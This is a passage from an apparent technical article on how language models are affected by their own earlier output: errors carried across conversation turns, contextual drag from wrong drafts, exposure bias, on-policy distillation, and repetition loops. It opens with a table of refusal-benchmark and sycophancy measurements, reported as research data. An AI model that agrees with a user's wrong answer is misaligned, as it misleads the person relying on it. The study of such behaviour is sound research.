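| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 57 | 17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | 5 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 33 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 14 | 13 |

The columns cover different models, so the comparison is rough, but much of the apparent effect on false answers and refusals seems to come from the questions. Persistence also fell sharply when Simhi and colleagues shuffled the topics. They conclude that carry-over depends on a coherent conversation, but the same drop would occur if similar questions had caused most of the persistence. The remaining effect on false answers is about three points in one small model.

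Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied mistakes that begin with missing information. In one of their problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. The answer is five hours. A simulated user reveals these facts one at a time and mentions the melting last. A model that answers before learning about the melting says three hours, and that wrong answer is already in the context when the last fact arrives.

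The researchers split 600 instructions in this way and ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. On average, performance was 39 per cent lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces together as a list kept 95 per cent of their normal performance, so little of the drop came from information lost in splitting. The models also kept most of their ability, as performance in their best runs fell by only 16 per cent, but the gap between the best and worst runs of the same task more than doubled. Performance fell about as much for two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, as for the others. Laban and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions that the model could later confuse with the user's requirements.

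A small additional trial better shows how much the earlier conversation hurts performance. At the end, the simulated user repeated every piece of the instruction in one message. GPT-4o's average score rose from 59 to 77 per cent, but it scored 91 per cent when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The earlier turns lowered the score by about 14 points even though the model had all the information. Those turns contained its premature answers but also much other text, so we can't tell from this trial whether mistakes caused the whole loss.

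In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to models being inherently unreliable. This gap may explain why the first answer goes wrong, but it is less clear that it explains why a model keeps relying on that answer after the user has supplied the missing facts. A more direct test would remove the model's turns and keep the user's. According to *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), earlier work found that software can sometimes leave out all the model's previous turns without making the conversation worse.

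### Newer and stronger models

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, give reasons to doubt that reasoning has solved the problem, despite the result for Qwen3 thinking models. They showed 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these drafts, and then had them solve the problem themselves. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of problems from mathematics competitions.

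| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 83 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61 | 47 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 | 36 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 51 | 18 | 21 |

The losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are small and, with only 60 problems in total, uncertain. The open models lost far more, including Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the family that resisted planted errors in the running-total task. The two tasks probably gave different results because the model could ignore its earlier answers in the running-total task, whereas here the draft was about the problem it had to solve, and the prompt told it to study the draft.

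Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tests. Cheng and colleagues also used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because it let them compare the structure of two solutions exactly. Attempts made after seeing a wrong draft resembled it more closely than attempts made without one, even when the models were told the draft was wrong, so a model can apparently reject an answer and still follow the approach behind it.

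The drafts in these tests came from a few open models, so the results are about errors in the context generally, whichever model made them. In a separate test, GPT-OSS 20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, and its accuracy fell with each round. When the researchers instead took the most common answer from independent attempts by the same model, accuracy rose with the number of attempts.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, report much larger losses in commercial models. They put wrong answers into the context, either as the assistant's earlier replies or as the user's suggestion, and asked the question again. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38 per cent on spatial geometry problems and 40 per cent on programming problems. In smaller open models, five repeated wrong replies instead of one lowered performance by at least a further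 14 per cent, although training on conversations containing mistakes reduced the problem.

These experiments make it easy to repeat a mistake. The planted answer was often the model's own most common error, the programming test used problems that the model had already failed once, and the user never objected to the earlier answer. Giving the same wrong answer five times is a serious fault in an assistant, but it is different from making new mistakes on new problems.

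There is little evidence that mistakes lead to new mistakes in strong models. In the conversations that Simhi and colleagues built, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were between 2 and 14 percentage points more likely to give a false answer after another false answer. Those figures were measured without the fixed-question control, which reduced the effect in Llama to only about three points. The most direct test plants errors in a hundred-turn history, but its only results for thinking models come from the Qwen3 family. None of these studies includes the strongest models released later in 2026, so it is unknown how much those models are affected by their own mistakes over a long run.

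## Is the loop fed text the network was never trained to read?

Pre-training never uses the network's own output, so the network may be unprepared for the text that the loop feeds it. This possible problem is called exposure bias. If generated text differs from human writing in ways that make the network's predictions worse, the next tokens will differ even more, and errors could accumulate. The running-total experiments showed that planted errors can lower a model's accuracy, but they did not test whether training without the model's own output was the cause.

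The network learns to predict human text well even though almost every passage of a few dozen words is new to it, so new text is not a problem in itself. The important questions are whether the network predicts worse after its own text than after human text, and whether the gap grows as the text gets longer.

### Learning to steer from recordings

The concern comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a skill from records of an expert. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, who keeps the car near the middle of the road. A small steering error takes the car towards the edge, where the program has no examples to follow, so its next error is likely to be larger.

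Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Let $\varepsilon$ be the program's average rate of wrong choices in situations that the expert gets into, and let each of $T$ steps cost at most 1. The expected total cost $J$ then satisfies

$$J(\text{program}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

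If the expert makes no errors, an error rate of 0.001 per step can lead to up to $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$ expected errors over 100 steps. If errors had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$.

The square combines two worst cases. The chance that the program ever leaves the expert's path is at most $T\varepsilon$, here 0.1. After leaving, it may make an error at every remaining step, up to 100 in all. If the program gets the first step wrong in 10 per cent of runs, errs at every later step of those runs, and makes no other errors, it averages ten errors per run even though nine runs in ten have none.

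Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an earlier example in which a model predicts a sequence from its own previous output. The expected number of errors is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

The same formula describes a model that should keep alternating "left, right, left, right" but has a chance $\varepsilon$ at each step of repeating the last word. After one slip, the words stay out of step with the correct sequence until another slip realigns them. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, about 4.7 words are wrong on average.

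But the model hasn't become worse at alternating, just as the model in the ledger experiment kept adding 1 correctly to a wrong count. If any alternating sequence were acceptable, the only errors would be the slips themselves, 0.1 on average. The growth of errors therefore depends on what counts as an error, and a story or an essay has no single correct text to match.

To avoid the quadratic growth, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in which the program first learns from the expert's recordings and then performs the task itself. The expert says what they would have done in each situation the program got into. These answers are added to the training data, a new program learns from the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. Counterfactual teaching, the remedy that Ortega and colleagues proposed for self-delusion, also relies on an expert who responds to the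 model's own choices.

If the trained program has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations its own choices lead to, its extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT\varepsilon$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can always keep that added cost to 3, then 100 steps at an error rate of 0.001 add at most 0.3. If a mistake can't be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

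### Scheduled sampling

Applying DAgger to text would require people to say how each of the network's half-finished texts should continue. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried a method that doesn't require this work on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. At each step, the training program randomly chooses whether the network reads the true previous word or a word it has just sampled. Early in training the network reads mostly true words, and the share of sampled words gradually rises. The word it has to predict always comes from the original text.

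In a test on captions for photographs, scheduled sampling raised a score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6, and Bengio and colleagues used it to win a captioning competition in 2015. A network that read only sampled words throughout training scored 11.2. When the replacement words were drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, the score was 29.2, so some of the gain came from simply disturbing the text. The method also helped in a grammar task where the network already made few mistakes. The team could not tell whether it helped there by preparing the network for its own output or by keeping it from fitting a small training set too closely.

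*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues, describes a method that trains the network on its own predictions. The network generates whole texts, and the method rewards it according to measures such as overlap with a reference text.

*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) identifies a fault in scheduled sampling that more data cannot fix. Suppose the training data consist of two greetings, "Good morning" and "Happy birthday", in equal numbers. The program picks "Happy birthday", but the coin flip results in the first word being replaced with one sampled from the network, which is "Good". The program then trains the network to predict "birthday" after "Good".

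If every first word is a sample, it has no connection with the second word of the original greeting. The best prediction after "Good" is then "morning" half the time and "birthday" half the time. If the coin keeps the true word in half of all cases, the best probability for "morning" after "Good" is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75,$$

so a quarter of the network's greetings would be mismatched even after unlimited training. Teacher forcing would teach the correct probability of 1. DAgger would too, because an expert who saw "Good" would answer "morning".

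Huszár shows that scheduled sampling generally pushes a network towards ignoring the words before the one it is predicting. A network that ignores its context recovers easily from mistakes, but it cannot write coherent text. Huszár suggests that the method won the competition because training stopped well before the network reached that point. *Professor Forcing* (2016), which introduces a rival method, accepts the objection.

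### What teacher forcing guarantees

Although teacher forcing never uses the network's own text, it does place a limit on how far that text can depart from the data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the distribution $P$ of human texts and the distribution $Q$ of texts from the network,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right].$$

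It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Its unit is the nat, the same unit as the training loss. Applying the chain rule to both probabilities splits it into one term per token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The left side compares whole human texts with whole rollouts from plain sampling at temperature 1. On the right, every context $x_{<t}$ comes from human text, as in teacher forcing. Each term is the network's excess loss at that position, which is its average loss minus the lowest loss any predictor could achieve. The divergence of whole generated texts from the data therefore equals the summed excess training loss. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses essentially this argument against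 the view that training on human contexts must produce a biased model.

Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a statement about what readers might see. For any property $A$ that a text can have, such as containing a contradiction,

$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

| Excess loss per token | Total over 100 tokens | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|
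| 0.0001 nats | 0.01 nats | 7 percentage points |
| 0.01 nats | 1 nat | 71 percentage points |

If 5 per cent of human passages of this length contain a contradiction, at most about 12 per cent of the first network's rollouts do. For the second network the limit is 76 per cent, which is a weak guarantee, and beyond 200 tokens the inequality gives no guarantee. The actual differences between rollouts and human passages may be much smaller than these limits allow.

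The networks in early studies of exposure bias were far from these figures. He et al. trained a 16-layer transformer on half of a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) on new articles was 27.8, compared with 24.0 for a network of the same design trained on the whole collection. The two losses differ by about 0.15 nats per word, so the first network's excess loss must be at least that large, and Pinsker's inequality gives no guarantee beyond about 13 words. Nobody can calculate a current model's excess loss exactly, because the lowest possible loss on human text is unknown.

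A perfect predictor, with no excess loss, would produce rollouts with the same distribution as human texts. The loop would then feed it the same kinds of context as training did, so there would be no exposure bias. It would still self-condition, like the network in the example of the careful and careless writers, because errors cluster in human texts too. A cluster of errors is therefore not enough to show exposure bias.

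This guarantee covers only text that the loop writes by itself. In the example with the prize and the frog, even a perfect predictor of the expert's records finds a frog half the time, so the outside world puts text into the context that never occurs in those records. Search results or error messages could do the same to a model that uses tools. The guarantee also doesn't cover greedy choice or other changes to the sampling rule, because they change $Q$.

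### When the network cannot match the data

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues that exposure bias is a failure to generalise. A sufficiently large network can learn to match its training data under teacher forcing, so the training method cannot be the whole problem. But the loss on a test set measures only how much probability the network gives to those particular human sentences. The loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to good sentences outside the test set or to nonsense. In Schmidt's view, methods such as scheduled sampling mainly keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, guided by some other idea of quality that their inventors rarely state.

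Later theory partly supports this defence of teacher forcing. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reconsider the quadratic bound for models trained with the logarithmic loss, which is used in pre-training. The old bound starts from an error rate per step, whereas the logarithmic loss is summed over a whole text, so a low total limits the chance that a rollout goes wrong anywhere. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, and some setting of the weights reproduces the expert exactly, errors grow at most in proportion to length. Without further assumptions, letting the model consult the expert during training cannot improve on this.

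Real networks may not be able to reproduce their data exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the network that training finds with the best one its design allows, and proves that under next-token prediction the gap can widen as texts get longer. A more robust form of training keeps this growth roughly proportional to length, but no next-token objective can do better in the worst case.

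The two greetings show how training can miss the best available network. Suppose a network is too weak to use the first word when predicting the second. Teacher forcing leads it to give every word a probability of one half, so half of its greetings are mismatched. The network could avoid all mismatches by always writing "Good morning", but it would then give "Happy birthday" a probability of zero, which would make its training loss infinite.

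| What the weak network writes | $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations equally often | 0.69 | infinite |
| Always "Good morning" | infinite | 0.69 |

The first measure, which teacher forcing minimises, penalises a network for giving too little probability to text that people write. The second, which swaps $P$ and $Q$, penalises it for producing text that people are unlikely to write. Huszár argues that the second is the better target for producing natural-looking text. However, it is impractical with human data, because it requires the probability that people would write each text the network produces, and the data contain only examples of human text, not their probabilities.

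The weak network's mismatches also aren't caused by reading its own output. If a person supplied the word "Good", the network would still continue with "birthday" half the time. Some faults that people attribute to exposure bias may be of this kind.

### Two attempts to measure the harm

To test for exposure bias, Tianxing He and colleagues gave their transformer the first 20 words of a Wikipedia article, followed by 20 to 60 more words from either the real article or the network's own output. The network then generated another 20 words. If its own text did harm, this continuation should have been better after the real article. On five automatic measures of quality and diversity, scores were at most 0.8 per cent better after the real article, and longer contexts made little difference. When the researchers shuffled the words of the real article instead, one of these scores fell by 6 to 9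 per cent.

Human ratings gave a similar result. On a scale from 0 to 5, raters scored the quality of the continuations at 3.74 after 20 words of human text and 3.72 after 20 words of the network's own text. With 60 words, the scores were 3.61 and 3.59. Ratings for consistency with the context differed by 3 to 4 per cent. Part of this difference may come from the context itself, since a passage that makes less sense is harder to match.

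A more direct test compares the network's probabilities with the true ones, but nobody knows the true probabilities of human text. He and colleagues therefore used a trained 16-layer network in place of human writers. They generated a training set with it and trained a 4-layer network on that set. The small network's predictions were between 0.1 and 2.7 per cent further from the large network's after its own text than after the large network's text. After shuffled text, they were almost 90 per cent further away.

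The damage from shuffled text also shrank as the network wrote more. Even after a series of random words, it went back to writing text with basic grammatical structure. He and colleagues call this self-recovery and suggest that it prevents errors from accumulating, though they note that a network that ignored its context altogether would also pass their tests. Recovering fluent English is also easier than recovering a fact. The model in the ledger experiment remained fluent for as long as it carried its false count.

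Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion. They let $\varepsilon_{\le l}$ stand for a network's average divergence per token from an ideal author over the first $l$ tokens, measured on human text. The total divergence on the network's own text is $\mathcal{R}_{\le l}$. If errors did not accumulate, this total would be $l\varepsilon_{\le l}$. The excess error, as a percentage, is

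$$\frac{\mathcal{R}_{\le l} - l\,\varepsilon_{\le l}}{l\,\varepsilon_{\le l}} \times 100.$$

The network was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Arora and colleagues used a GPT-2 model further trained on Wikipedia articles in place of the ideal author. They used 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each and generated texts of up to 512 tokens.

| Rule for choosing tokens | Excess error | Repeated four-token phrases |
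|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search | 70% | 81% |
| Temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Top-k, $k = 100$ | 35% | 17% |
| Top-p, $p = 0.94$ | 49% | 22% |
| Human text | | 3% |

The percentage rose almost in proportion to length, so Arora and colleagues describe the total error as growing nearly quadratically. That describes the shape of the curve, but the amounts are modest. An excess of 39 per cent makes the total error 1.39 times what it would be without accumulation, whereas the quadratic bound would allow it to be 512 times as large for a text of 512 tokens.

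They also found that perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, does not reflect this growth. Its logarithm correlated at 0.9997 with the error per token on human text, but at only 0.40 with the error per token on the network's own text. The high correlation is expected because the two quantities are nearly the same by definition, so the low one is a better reason to test models on the text they generate.

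The two studies measured much the same ratio: a network's divergence after its own text divided by its divergence after the author's text. He and colleagues found a ratio between 1.00 and 1.03 in their second test, while Arora and colleagues found one between 1.25 and 1.70. The results may differ partly because Arora and colleagues used texts several times longer, and partly because they used KL divergence, which has no upper limit, so a few terrible predictions can add a great deal to the total.

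The choice of author probably mattered too. The small network of He and colleagues was trained on its author's output, while GPT-2 was trained on web pages and then compared with a model specialized in Wikipedia. If GPT-2's text drifted into the style of a blog, this would count as accumulating error even if the text was good. The Wikipedia model's predictions are also hard to trust after strange text, because its training data contained little such text.

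Lower excess error did not always go with better text, either. Top-p sampling had more excess error than plain sampling but did better in the tests by Holtzman and colleagues that included human ratings. Both studies used networks that are tiny by current standards, so their percentages can't be applied to recent models.

### A teacher for the student's own text

DAgger needs an expert who can comment on every situation the learner gets into, and for text a second network can do this work. Distillation trains one network, the student, to copy another, the teacher, which is usually larger. In its older form, the student learns under teacher forcing from texts that the teacher has written. On-policy distillation uses the student's own texts:

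1. The loop runs the student on a prompt until it has produced a complete answer.
2. The teacher reads this answer in a single forward pass, which gives its probability for every token that the student chose.
3. The training program compares the two probabilities at each token. If the student gave a token 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the difference between their logarithms is about 1.6, and the program makes that token less likely in that context. If the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, the program makes the token more likely.
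4. The program updates the student's weights, and the student writes new answers.

With $\pi_S$ for the student, $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $y$ for an answer, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

By the chain rule, this sum equals the divergence of the student's whole answers from the teacher's. This is the measure Huszár preferred, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$, with the teacher in place of human writers. It becomes practical because a teacher network, unlike a collection of human texts, can assign a probability to any text. The drawbacks are that the student learns to write like the teacher, including its faults, and that the program must keep generating new answers one token at a time. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own rollouts, but it typically gives one reward for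 a whole answer instead of a comparison at every token.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, applied on-policy distillation to models damaged by compression. They stored small models' weights at an average of less than three bits each, which reduced accuracy on mathematics and programming problems to zero. Distillation under teacher forcing repaired some of the damage, but less on tasks with longer answers. The figures below are averages for three Qwen3 models at two levels of compression.

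| Task | Typical length of the original model's answer | Share of original performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions with listed options | none generated | 86% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 130 tokens | 56% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 130 tokens | 59% |
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 410 tokens | 27% |
| Harder competition problems (AMC23) | 3,200 tokens | 16% |

Exposure bias would produce this pattern, though the tasks with longer answers are also harder. After compression, 70 per cent of the smallest model's answers on MATH-500 ended in repeated phrases, up from 12 per cent before. After on-policy distillation, that share fell to 17 per cent and accuracy rose from 10.4 to 24.2 per cent, close to the 27.2 per cent it scored before compression.

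Training on the student's own text may not account for all of this improvement. The on-policy stage also rewarded correct answers, and the smallest model had a larger model as its teacher. Chen and colleagues report that more distillation under teacher forcing, with the same training texts and number of updates, helped much less. Extra training is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this comparison does not separate the effect of training on the student's own text from the effect of the rewards.

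The teacher has a problem similar to the student's, because its training did not prepare it for the student's mistakes. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this reversed exposure bias. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, they used Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS 120B as teachers for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. When the student wrote the reasoning, the teachers consistently gave its tokens lower probabilities than the student did. As the reasoning got longer, the teachers' predictions after the student's text also diverged further from their predictions after their own text.

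Neither observation proves that the teachers gave poor guidance. On average, any network gives its own samples at least as high a log probability as another network does, so even an ideal teacher would tend to score the student's samples lower than the student does. Two different chains of reasoning should also lead to different predictions. The experiments of Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence. In them, the two models used as teachers here solved far fewer problems after reading a single wrong draft. A teacher affected in this way may also be worse at judging how a wrong solution should continue.

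Wang and colleagues propose having the teacher take over before the student's text gets too bad. Their method scores each step of the student's reasoning by the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities for its tokens. If those probabilities are 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, the score is about 0.62. The student continues while the score stays above a threshold, which is lower where the teacher is uncertain and several continuations could be right. When a score falls below the threshold, the program looks back for the step where the score dropped most sharply, since an error often becomes visible only later. The teacher then continues from just before that step.

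The training text keeps the student's failed attempt, adds a transition, and ends with the teacher's correction. This trains the student to recover from its own mistakes, while the teacher writes from a context that still makes sense. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of about 3 per cent on reasoning tasks. They attribute it to reducing both kinds of exposure bias, but examples of self-correction might help even if the teacher had no trouble judging bad text.

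## Where does the loop settle if it is left running?

After compression, the smallest model in the distillation experiment ended most of its answers to competition problems in repeated phrases. Those rollouts would presumably have kept repeating until they reached the length limit. An attractor is a kind of text that many different rollouts reach and seldom leave. To see where the loop settles in general, we can imagine that it ignores the end marker and runs forever, deleting the oldest token at each step once the window is full.

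### Every text is a state

Under these conditions, the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the text in the window, regardless of how it was produced. This makes the process a Markov chain whose state is the whole text in the window, not just the last token. Only the newly added token is random, so every full window has as many possible successors as the vocabulary has tokens.

Nardo uses this description in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* to explain why models get stuck. Suppose GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens contains only zeros. The network gives almost all its probability to another zero, and when the loop adds that zero and deletes the oldest one, the window is unchanged. Even after 5,000 zeros, the network's input is still 2,048 zeros, so its output cannot depend on the length of the run. Nardo calls this an absorbing state.

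A window full of "the dog and the dog and" leads to a cycle of three states, which differ in their first word. A window of random zeros and ones leads to more windows of the same kind, so the text stays just as dull but never settles into a fixed pattern. Nardo calls all of these mode collapse but concedes that the label is subjective. Powers of two also lead to more powers of two, and readers may disagree about whether that is boring.

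*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that the loop, treated as a Markov chain, has exactly one stationary distribution if the temperature is above zero. This distribution is how often each possible text occurs in the long run. Every prompt eventually leads to the same distribution, so the loop cannot stay stuck on one text forever.

The proof relies on the softmax never giving a probability of exactly zero. The loop can get from any full window to any other by sampling the second window's tokens in order, which pushes out all the old text. Each draw has a nonzero probability, so the whole sequence does too. A window that repeats a single token can also follow itself after one step, so the chain can't be limited to visiting some texts only at, say, even-numbered steps. A finite chain with both properties has a single stationary distribution.

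The two accounts are consistent if "absorbing" means "very rarely left", which is how Nardo explains it. If each new zero has a probability of 0.9999, some other token will appear about once every 10,000 steps. Even then the run may continue, because the network may well predict zeros again after one stray token.

The theorem depends on how the loop chooses tokens. Greedy choice involves no chance, and the number of possible windows is finite, so the loop must eventually return to an earlier window and then repeat the same cycle forever. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced to keep nonsense out of the text, can also turn a repetition that the loop would rarely leave into one it can never leave. If a zero has a probability of 0.9999 and $p$ is 0.95, the program keeps only the zero, so the loop cannot choose anything else.

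### Why the theorem predicts little

Zekri and colleagues also give a limit on how slowly the chain can approach its long-run frequencies. Let $K$ be the length of the window, $\pi_j$ the long-run frequency of text $j$, and $\varepsilon$ the smallest probability of getting from any full window to any other in $K$ steps. Then after $n$ tokens

$$\left|P(\text{text } j \text{ after } n \text{ tokens}) - \pi_j\right| \le (1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1}.$$

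The probabilities of all the windows that could follow a given one after $K$ steps add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1 divided by the number of windows. For GPT-3 that makes $\varepsilon$ at most about $10^{-9628}$. The right-hand side then falls to one half only after more than $10^{9627}$ windows of text. The chain might converge much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. When Zekri and colleagues plot this bound for three real language models, they appear to set $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, which is too large by thousands of orders of magnitude.

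A more practical difficulty is that the theorem gives every text shorter than the window a long-run frequency of zero, because such texts are only a passing stage. A model with a million-token window that writes 50,000 tokens never leaves this stage, so the theorem does not describe anything it writes.

The theory is more useful for understanding temperature. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on 40 binary digits that followed a simple rule. Its window held three digits, so it had only 14 possible states. The model reached its long-run frequencies after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached them after a million steps.

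*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that fill in gaps in a text instead of extending it. A program repeatedly blanks out a token and samples a replacement from the model. At a temperature of 0.1, a sentence about rabies vaccination kept much of its meaning for thousands of steps, and at 0.01 it barely changed in 10,000. At temperatures above 2, the text turned into nonsense. Physicists use "metastable" for states that, like the rabies sentence at low temperature, look permanent over any period one is likely to observe but are not.

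### Two small probabilities

A chain with only two states shows how rare events can dominate a long run. Suppose a model writes either ordinary text or a repetitive loop. At each token, ordinary text turns into the loop with probability $a = 0.001$, and the loop turns back into ordinary text with probability $b = 0.0001$. (The figures are invented.)

The chance of entering the loop at least once within 1,000 tokens is

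$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

In the long run, moves into the loop must be as frequent as moves out of it. If $s$ is the share of tokens in the loop, then $(1-s)\,a = s\,b$, so

$$s = \frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{0.001}{0.0011} \approx 0.91.$$

In the long run, the model spends 91 per cent of its tokens in the loop, although it is very unlikely to enter or leave the loop on any one pass. A stretch of ordinary text lasts 1,000 tokens on average, and a stretch in the loop lasts 10,000. If a rollout starts with ordinary text, the chance that it is in the loop at token $n$ is $s\,[1-(1-a-b)^n]$, where $a$ and $b$ are the chances of entering and leaving the loop on each pass, and $s = a/(a+b)$ is the long-run share of tokens in the loop.

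| Tokens written | Has entered the loop at least once | Is in the loop now |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 61% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 91% |

Nine in ten of this model's 100-token answers contain no repetition, so a test at that length could easily make repetition seem like a minor fault.

The example also casts doubt on how Zekri and colleagues interpret the stationary distribution. They describe it as a proxy for the model's understanding of language that captures how often tokens occurred in training. But the long-run share of repetitive text depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities, those of entering and leaving a loop. If the true chance of leaving is 0.01 and the network learns 0.0001, that share rises from 9 to 91 per cent. Pre-training would hardly correct this error, because repetitive stretches are rare in human text and the extra loss on them is small.

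### How repetition feeds itself

In real models, the chance of leaving a loop is not constant. Jan K illustrates this with a coin flip in an article that calls the study of such patterns "semiotic physics". The researchers had OpenAI's ada model write a series of zeros and ones by setting the probability of every other token to zero. A fair coin has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing any particular series of 20 flips, but ada was far more likely to produce an unbroken run of zeros. Once the same token had come up four or five times in a row, the model predicted it again with high probability. As an invented example, if the first five zeros had a probability of 0.5 each and the next 15 had a probability of 0.95 each, a run of 20 zeros would have a probability of 1.4 per cent.

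The article also originally claimed that the probability of getting from one token to another shrinks as the text between them gets longer. After commenters pointed out that this is false in general, Jan K revised the article. He now proves only that the probability of a particular text shrinks towards zero as tokens are added, provided that no next token ever gets a probability too close to 1. A strong loop breaks this condition, so the probability of an endless repetition can stay above zero.

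Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to repetition in 2019 by showing that GPT-2 produced generic and repetitive text under methods that favour probable tokens. In 2022, Jin Xu and colleagues named the effect self-reinforcement. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a tendency to repeat earlier sentences that grows stronger as the model repeats them.

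Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) show in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that a very small share of repetitive training text can make a model repeat itself. They trained a small transformer on walks through a diagram. From the starting point, a walk moved to a junction with probability 0.7, and from the junction it turned back to the start with probability 0.3. One training example in a thousand only went back and forth between these two points. When those examples were included, the trained network's probability of turning back rose towards 1 the more often it had already turned back, whereas without them the probability stayed roughly constant.

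Bayes' rule gives the reason, as it did for the careful and careless writers. An ordinary walk makes a complete trip to the junction and back with probability $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, while a looping example always does. After five trips in a row, the odds that the text is a looping example are

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999 \times 0.21^5} \approx 2.5,$$

which is a probability of 71 per cent. After eight trips it is more than 99 per cent. An ideal predictor would therefore also expect a loop to continue. Its mistake, if it makes one, is to treat its own sampled steps as evidence of what kind of text it is in.

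A model that leaves a loop with a constant probability of 10 per cent per repetition always gets out eventually, after ten repetitions on average. But if the probability starts at 10 per cent and halves with each repetition, there is an 81 per cent chance that the model never gets out. A finite window prevents this. Once the loop fills the window, further repetitions add no evidence, so the probability of leaving stops falling and stays slightly above zero. Longer windows let more evidence build up, which is why Nardo expects them to make such states harder to leave.

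### Reasoning models that loop

Repetition became less common as models grew and training data improved, but it returned with models that write long chains of thought. Pipis and colleagues tested several open reasoning models on the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

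All the models looped at low temperature. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, looped in 76 per cent of its answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37 per cent. Under greedy choice, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the model whose answers it was trained on, looped in only 4 per cent. Looping was more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 per cent of its attempts at the hardest third of the problems and 13 per cent at the easiest third.

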